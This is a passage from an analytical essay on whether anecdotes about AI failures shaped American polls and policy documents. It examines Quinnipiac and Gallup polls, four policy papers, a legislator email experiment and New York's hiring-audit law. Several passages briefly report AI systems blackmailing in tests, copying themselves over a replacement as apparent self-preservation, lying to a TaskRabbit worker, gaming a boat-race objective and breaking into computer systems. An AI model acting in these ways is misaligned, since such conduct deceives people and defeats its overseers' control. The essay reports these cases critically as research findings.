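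The evidence for mid-2025 is better. Quinnipiac asked about AI in April 2025, before the first reports that models had resorted to blackmail in tests, and repeated some of its questions in March 2026. By 23 June 2025, Fortune (2025) was reporting such behavior in models from several companies. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of respondents in the later poll expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points. Trend tables from Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) show that the share who thought AI would reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%.

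The blackmail story is a poor explanation for these large changes. It has nothing to do with employment, yet fear of job losses rose at least as much as the general expectation of harm. During those months, executives were also predicting mass layoffs, more people were using AI, and four technology companies were planning to spend a combined $650 billion on it. A repeated poll question about AI acting against its owners would be a much better test of the story's effect, though it still could not separate that effect from the effects of other news.

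Other trends look different. Gallup (2026) found that 79% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over ten years, compared with 73% in 2025 and 75% before that. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest was about 46% in both late 2024 and August 2026, but it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. People often take their view of an issue from their party, so the change of president between the two surveys is a more natural explanation than a frightening anecdote, which would not obviously reassure Republicans.

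In autumn 2026, many news stories warned about rogue AI agents, after Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into real computer systems. Yet in Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Other fears may still have risen, since people may not think of a rogue agent as part of daily life. The effect of the October disclosure about government websites is harder still to assess, because the Associated Press published its poll the day before the disclosure and the ABC poll began the same day. Leaders of AI companies were also calling for a slowdown that autumn, and data centres had become an issue in the midterm elections.

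Comparing polls from different organisations can suggest a trend where there is none. A Fox News poll in January found that 59% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a figure of 71% from a May poll, and the Associated Press poll in October found 64%. The three polls came from different organisations with different samples, and those differences could explain the whole apparent rise and fall in alarm.

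### Public fears and the news

If the news shaped people's fears directly, people should most fear the risks that journalists cover most. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to find and classify the harms in English-language news from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of these articles, 12,385 described negative effects of AI.

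The most common category in the American articles was social, economic and environmental harms (37.3%), followed by misuse by malicious people (31.1%), discrimination and toxic content (20.2%), system failures and safety (20.0%) and misinformation (19.5%). An article could count in more than one category. The top two categories roughly match what Americans tell pollsters they fear, which is lost jobs and people using AI to do harm, but the first also includes damage to the environment and culture.

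The study puts loss of control under system failures and safety, along with programs that just work badly, so it can't show how much of the news was about rogue AI. Within that category, right-leaning American outlets concentrated on extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning ones wrote more about systems that were unreliable or easy to break.

That makes it harder to argue that news coverage simply produces fear. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a September poll, found that 53% of Democrats considered the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. If reading about extinction were the main cause of concern, one might expect Republicans to be more worried. But Republicans don't read only right-leaning outlets, and coverage may have changed after October 2024.

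Two people who tell a pollster that AI is biased may also disagree about whom it is biased against, because they may have different stories in mind. Right-leaning outlets wrote about discrimination in a larger share of their articles (36.1%) than left-leaning ones did (24.9%). Their examples included Google's Gemini portraying America's founders as people of colour, while those in left-leaning outlets included mortgage software that disadvantaged applicants of colour.

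Allaham and colleagues could also retrieve only 17.5% of the news articles they had identified, partly because many were behind paywalls, so their results describe free news better than news in general.

### Whether people picture a film

Researchers often suggest that the public gets its idea of AI danger from dystopian films. Brauner and colleagues write that simplified narratives and popular media often shape public opinion. However, their survey did not record what participants had watched, and they acknowledge that it did not capture the motives behind participants' ratings.

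Some of the survey data do fit the plot of a film like *The Terminator*. The public rated the likelihood of AI having its own consciousness within ten years only slightly below the midpoint of the scale (−10.7), while the experts thought it much less likely (−51.7). The public was also more inclined than the experts to believe that AI would come to see humans as a threat.

But such a picture does not dominate people's fears. Few people think first of robots or science fiction, more Americans worry about human misuse than about autonomous agents, and Germans rated criminal misuse as more likely and riskier than any of the threats from AI itself listed in the table. Films may instead give people a way to talk about fears that come from elsewhere. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to the Associated Press about its poll, mentioned *The Terminator* and said that people relate to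 it, but his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

A third of Americans worry more about autonomous agents. Their concern has some basis in fact, since agents broke into real computer systems in 2026.

### How a question can create a fear of extinction

In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but far fewer people expect it to happen. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

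The two results need not conflict. Suppose that, out of 100 people, 27 think extinction is likely, 46 put the chance at 5% and find that troubling, and 27 are not troubled at all. The sizes of the last two groups are invented to match the polls. Then 73 people are concerned that extinction could happen, and 27 of them expect it to happen. A headline based on the question that asks what "could" happen would describe nearly three times as many people as one based on the question that asks what is "likely".

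Only 6% of voters in Jain's poll listed AI among their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but left AI off that list. Saying that this 25% "don't care" is harsh, because they may doubt that voting can make a difference, or have more urgent worries about rent or medical bills. Some may also have given a weakly held answer to a question they had never thought about before.

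The German survey suggests that people sometimes answer such questions loosely. The public rated AI that destroys humanity as slightly more useful than AI that creates valuable works of art (−29.4 against −37.6), which hardly anyone can have meant. Participants had to give 75 ratings of AI scenarios, and the typical person finished the whole survey in under ten minutes, or less than eight seconds per rating.

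The details in a poll question can move answers in either direction. Slingshot Strategies found people sceptical about AI in war when it asked in general terms. When it described the American military using AI to identify over 2,000 targets in Iran, at a pace impossible without AI, the largest group was supportive. The description included the speed but not the casualties, and a question about the school that was hit would probably have lowered support.

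The order of questions can have a similar effect. Slingshot Strategies also quoted Musk's claim that AI is far more dangerous than nuclear warheads before asking whether people trusted him to manage the risk. If the next question were about extinction, more people would probably call it likely because they would still be thinking about the warheads. A pollster can measure this effect by asking a random half of the sample about extinction before the alarming material and the other half after it.

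Pollsters can also give respondents a good argument against each answer. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, did this for most of its policy questions and asked several in more than one form. Its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that support for oversight persisted across the versions. This is a useful check on a poll by a group with a position to defend, but a question about regulation can't establish how many people expect extinction.

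The Android Central headline *A poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* presents a YouGov result as a prediction that most people share, whereas the figure in Jain's poll was 27%. Landymore's (2026) headline, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, describes the result of a Politico poll as terror. In Quinnipiac's poll the same month, the strongest answer on human survival was "very concerned", and 38% chose it.

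## Which anecdotes reach policy documents and legislators

An anecdote could shape policy without changing poll results if it reached the people who write the rules. The documents that advisers and officials write for them show which anecdotes reached them.

Four policy documents together cover bias, badly specified objectives and loss of control. Rudner and Toner's *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (2021) explains badly specified objectives to policymakers. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, published it. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) sets out five principles for automated systems, and its chapter on bias is titled *Algorithmic Discrimination Protections*. The UK government's *Frontier AI* is a discussion paper on the most capable general-purpose models, written for the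 2023 AI Safety Summit. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025) is a background paper for a hearing of state legislators.

In the table, "too early" means the document came out before the story. The White House column covers only the chapter on bias.

| Story | Rudner and Toner, 2021 | White House, 2022 | UK government, 2023 | California committee, 2025 |
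|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank detector | No | No | No | No |
| Google Photos labels | No | No | No | No |
| Tay | No | No | No | No |
| COMPAS | No | No | No | Yes |
| Amazon's hiring tool | Yes | Yes, without naming Amazon | No | Yes |
| Dutch benefits scandal | No | No | No | No |
| Boat race | Yes | No | Only in a source it cites | Yes |
| TaskRabbit worker | Too early | Too early | No | Yes |
| Air Force drone | Too early | Too early | No | No |
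| Blackmail test | Too early | Too early | Too early | No |

Most of the stories are missing from all four documents. The blackmail test was probably too new for the California paper, which came out in the same month as Anthropic's system card. The tank detector story had been around for decades, but the California committee uses a real medical case to explain spurious cues instead. Researchers trained models on data from 15,000 pneumonia patients, and one of the most accurate models recommended sending people with asthma home. Asthmatics in the data had died less often than other patients, but only because hospitals automatically gave them extra care.

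The UK government paper contains almost no anecdotes. It says that researchers have observed many cases of unintended goals in the laboratory, and a note cites DeepMind's post on specification gaming, where an official who followed the reference would find the boat. Another note describes the robot hand that fooled its human judges. The paper also cites OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 but leaves out the story of the TaskRabbit worker. Its evidence on lying comes from an experiment with simple deception games, in which larger models lied more persuasively. That experiment compared several models, so it is better evidence than one conversation.

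### Three versions of the Amazon story

Each of the three documents that mention Amazon's tool differs from Dastin's Reuters article, on which the story rests:

| | What the tool learned from | What it did to women | Whether Amazon used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dastin's article | Résumés sent to Amazon over ten years | Gave some of them lower ratings | Recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone |
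| Rudner and Toner | Résumés of people Amazon had hired | Gave lower ratings to résumés with female-coded language | Unclear |
| White House | Features of the company's employees | "rejected women applicants" | Not mentioned |
| California committee | Résumés sent to Amazon over ten years | Excluded them from the acceptable candidates | Amazon decided in 2015 not to automate its hiring |

Rudner and Toner use Amazon's hiring tool as an example of a badly chosen objective. They argue that Amazon wanted strong candidates, but the tool looked for people like those Amazon had already hired. The evidence is less clear than they suggest, because Dastin reported that the models learned from the résumés Amazon received, which would have included those of many people it turned down. They are right to be cautious about how far Amazon used the tool.

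The White House's Blueprint uses the tool as one of ten examples of discrimination and says it rejected women. "Rejected" is too strong, since Dastin identified no woman who missed out on a job because of a low rating. Axios' *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field* (2022), published the same day as the Blueprint, also reported that the tool had rejected women. Its readers could reasonably have thought that the government had established this, but the White House cited only Dastin's article.

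The California committee uses the Amazon story to show that biased data produce biased decisions. It describes the training data correctly but gets the ending wrong, because Amazon noticed the problem by 2015 and may have kept the team going until early 2017. The accounts in all three documents come from five anonymous people who spoke to one reporter, though a legislator who read all three might think the case had three sources.

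All three also omit that the tool's results were close to random. That fact would have fit especially well in the California paper, which has a separate section on automated tools that do not work.

### What the other stories had to prove

Rudner and Toner and the California committee, whose documents are the two that include the boat race, both describe it accurately but draw very different conclusions. Rudner and Toner say such simple cases are less relevant to senior decision-makers because engineers usually notice them before a system is in use. They want policymakers to worry about subtler faults, such as recommendation software that maximises the time people spend on a site and ends up promoting extremist content. The California committee cites Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* for the story and warns that similar misalignment could be catastrophic once AI has critical roles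 in society.

The committee's account of the TaskRabbit test is less accurate. The committee cites the test as evidence that some AI systems have rudimentary abilities to "evade human oversight", but leaves out that researchers had told GPT-4 to hire someone and that a researcher made every click. The test could hardly have shown the model escaping oversight under those conditions. GPT-4 did lie to the worker, and the paper could have cited that as evidence of deception instead.

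The next example in the same paper is a model that copied itself over its replacement, "suggesting a goal of self-preservation". The example comes from Apollo Research, where testers had told the model to pursue its assigned goal at all costs. The committee adds that all these behaviours occurred in research settings and that experts disagree about the danger. This caution is useful, but legislators can't learn from it which parts of the behaviour the researchers had set up.

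The committee quotes ProPublica's findings on COMPAS correctly. It then says the disparities mirror injustices in California's criminal justice system, although the data came from a county in Florida. It also leaves out Northpointe's defence. Several pages later, in a passage on auditing, it explains that a system usually cannot satisfy two definitions of fairness at once, but does not connect this with COMPAS.

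### Whether each kind of rule has its own stories

The California committee puts Amazon and COMPAS under automated decisions, and the boat and the TaskRabbit worker under loss of control. As one might expect, stories about bias appear in discussions of discrimination, and stories about gaming and deception in discussions of advanced models. The paper calls the risks of automated decisions "concrete" and "common", and those of loss of control "speculative and remote" for the moment.

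The other documents fit less well. A few pages after the boat example, Rudner and Toner discuss Amazon's tool as another case of a badly specified objective. The UK government paper is about advanced models but contains none of the famous deception stories, and it says that discrimination by a biased model "can be seen as a kind of alignment problem". The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) classes both bias and loss of control as malfunctions. The 2026 report illustrates misalignment with a chatbot that threatened a user.

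The bias stories in the White House's chapter on discrimination are also weak support for the pattern, because such a chapter could hardly use any other kind. The California paper is better evidence, since both kinds of story were available and their placement was a choice. But it is one paper, and the reading habits of one or two staff members could explain that choice.

Four documents are far too few to show how often policymakers encounter these anecdotes. None of the four comes from Congress. A proper count there would cover hearings and bills since 2023, including those that discuss AI risk without telling an anecdote. None of the four is a law. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy describes the Blueprint as non-binding and not government policy, and the UK government describes its own paper in much the same way.

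### An experiment on 7,300 legislative offices

Finding a story in a document doesn't show that it affected anyone. The best evidence on whether stories get legislators' attention is *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023), which tested this on working politicians.

In late 2021 they worked with an AI think tank to email the offices of all US state legislators, more than 7,300. Each office received one of six messages about AI, chosen at random, with an invitation to a webinar that December. The messages contained either a narrative, expert information with a fact sheet, or, for the control group, basic background on the think tank and a link to its website. Each kind came in two versions, one about economic and geopolitical competition and the other about AI's social and ethical effects.

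*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) gives two examples of the narratives, one about growing competition between the United States and China and the other about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Only the second resembles the anecdotes about AI failures.

The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Compared with the control group, engagement was 28% higher among offices that received expert information and 34% higher among those that received a narrative. Schiff and Schiff conclude that narratives were as effective as expert information but do not claim they were more effective.

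These percentages are relative to the control group, so the number of extra offices that engaged could be small. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the control group engaged and that the three kinds of content went to equal numbers of offices. The rates would then be 6.4% for expert information and 6.7% for narratives. That is a difference of about seven offices out of more than 2,400 in each group, which chance alone would often produce.

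The ethical theme drew as much engagement as the economic one, regardless of party. A story about a wrongful arrest can therefore apparently engage legislators as much as one about China, even if they mainly think of AI as an industry. Engagement was higher in states that had not yet passed laws on AI, where a first story may do more to shape how people see the issue. It was also higher in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions. Schiff and Schiff point out that the legislatures that most need outside information are therefore less likely to respond to it.

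All this happened a year before ChatGPT's release. Legislators now hear about AI constantly, so an email about it may get less attention, whether or not it tells a story.

### Why a click is not a vote

Schiff and Schiff call narratives "just as persuasive" as expert information and write that stories appear to help legislators learn about an issue quickly, but the experiment did not measure persuasion or knowledge. An aide might click on the story about Robert Williams because the legislator already opposes facial recognition, or supports it and wants to prepare a reply. Attending a webinar takes more effort, but people can attend one and disagree with all of it.

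A large increase in clicks could have almost no effect on laws. If 5% of 7,300 offices would click on a plain message, a 34% increase would add 124 clicks to the original 365. If one in a hundred of those extra clicks changed a legislator's vote, the campaign would change about one vote across 50 states. One vote can decide a close bill, but nobody knows the real proportion of clicks that change votes, and the 34% figure does not measure it.

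Another experiment came closer to measuring votes. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes working for a caucus in a southern state legislature. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and gave each of about 75 legislators four, chosen at random. He could then test whether a briefing changed the position a legislator took on a bill.

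The same design could test an AI anecdote. Every legislator would receive a briefing on a bill about hiring software, and a random half would also receive the Amazon story in it. The difference in support between the two groups would show the story's effect. But with only 75 legislators, the test would probably be too small to detect an effect as small as those in most research on narratives.

Who tells the story may also matter. *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* (Brennen, 2025) reports a Penn State study in which policymakers engaged more with emails about research on substance use when the senders described their own experience of it. If that holds for AI, a rejected applicant's email might get more attention than a think tank's summary of the Amazon case. The study again measured engagement, and its subject affects many families directly.

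Stories could also reach legislators through public opinion, but this may happen only for some subjects. *Is technology governance changing* (2024) found that the public influenced policymakers' attention to AI only when discussing its economic side, and had no special influence on attention to its ethical implications. Stories about job losses, which polls show are a common fear, would reach legislators this way more easily than stories about a biased hiring tool or a chatbot that lied.

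### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's law on automated hiring tools is a reasonable test of whether an anecdote led to a rule, because it deals with the same problem as the Amazon story and came after it. Dastin's article appeared in October 2018. The city council received the bill in 2020 and passed it in 2021. The law requires employers who use these tools to have independent auditors check them for bias every year.

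The main evidence that the Amazon story influenced the New York law is that it came first and concerned the same subject. By 2020 it was probably the best-known example of biased hiring software, and a council member could have used it to explain the bill in two sentences. The California committee describes both the Amazon tool and the New York law but doesn't claim that one led to the other.

Several other causes are plausible. The council had already voted in December 2017, ten months before Dastin's article, to set up a task force on algorithms used by city agencies. The California paper credits Cathy O'Neil's 2016 book *Weapons of Math Destruction* as a catalyst for the wider movement to hold algorithms accountable. Discrimination in hiring was also already illegal, so legislators were extending an old rule to new software and did not need a story to see that such discrimination was wrong.

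Party politics is another possible explanation. *Investigating the Politics and Content of US State Artificial Intelligence Legislation* found that Democrats and liberal lawmakers were more likely to support consumer protection rules for AI. If city politicians behave like state ones, New York's heavily Democratic council might have passed such a law anyway. The paper also found that states made less AI policy when unemployment and inflation were rising, so a law's timing can depend on the economy as well as the news.

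The law also fits the Amazon case less well than it seems to. It covers tools that employers use, but Amazon said its recruiters never used this one to evaluate candidates. Amazon also found the bias without an outside auditor. A bias audit would not have caught the tool's other fault, because software that rated everyone at random would treat men and women alike and could pass. A council working closely from Dastin's article might also have required employers to show that their tools could identify good workers.

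The story may well have helped supporters explain the bill, but the evidence that the law depended on it is weak. A sponsor's account or an early draft could strengthen the case.

An anecdote's influence is even harder to trace when a document contains many examples. California's legislature adopted the Blueprint's five principles in 2023, and according to the California committee, they shaped a 2025 bill on automated decisions in areas such as employment. The Blueprint includes the Amazon story, but the principle against discrimination would have been in the document without it, because nine other examples in the same chapter supported that principle.

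The European Union's AI Act drew on even more sources. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) describes preparations that began in 2018 with a group of 52 experts. The group considered more than 500 submissions for its ethics guidelines, over 350 organisations tried out its checklist, and more than 1,250 others commented on a later policy paper. The Commission published its proposal in April 2021, before the TaskRabbit, drone and blackmail stories appeared, so they cannot have influenced it. The older stories could have, but any one of them would have been a small part of that material.

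Stories about loss of control are less likely to persuade officials who ask for systematic evidence. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, writing that the state could not wait for a catastrophe but that its rules had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". One test of GPT-4 or one boat race would not meet that standard, but repeated tests with published rates of the behavior might.

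### From news story to statistic

Incident databases can make anecdotes look more like the evidence Newsom wanted. A journalist reports a failure, and someone submits the article to a database such as the AI Incident Database. The entry lists a title, date, harmed parties and alleged developer, and an editor or automated classifier assigns it to a category. A briefing for legislators can then cite the number of entries in that category.

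Each step makes the story easier to use and removes some of the doubt expressed about it. An article may include the word "reportedly", but that caveat is lost when the incident is counted in a total. For example, an official who saw a total that included the database's entries for the tank detector and the TaskRabbit test would not learn from it that both stories have problems.

The totals also depend on how much journalists write about AI. Suppose that AI systems fail 1,000 times a year in ways worth recording, and that the press reports 5% of the failures one year and 10% the next. The database would grow by 50 entries in the first year and 100 in the second, even though the number of failures had not changed. If the number of systems in use had also doubled, each system would have become half as likely to fail.

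A database is still useful to someone drafting a rule because it collects the original reports in one place and can show that a kind of failure has recurred in different companies and countries. A drafter who wants an example of biased hiring software could look there for a better-documented case than Amazon's. The safest way to use an entry is to find the reports behind it.

Mandatory reporting would reduce dependence on the press. In 2023 a group of prominent scientists from China and several Western countries recommended that governments track AI incidents themselves. The AI Act, as the California committee summarises it, requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems on the market. If regulators also know how widely companies use each system, they can calculate a base rate, which news stories can't provide. But such a rule would miss many instructive failures.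 It would not have covered the boat race or Amazon's experimental tool, because neither system was ever on the market.
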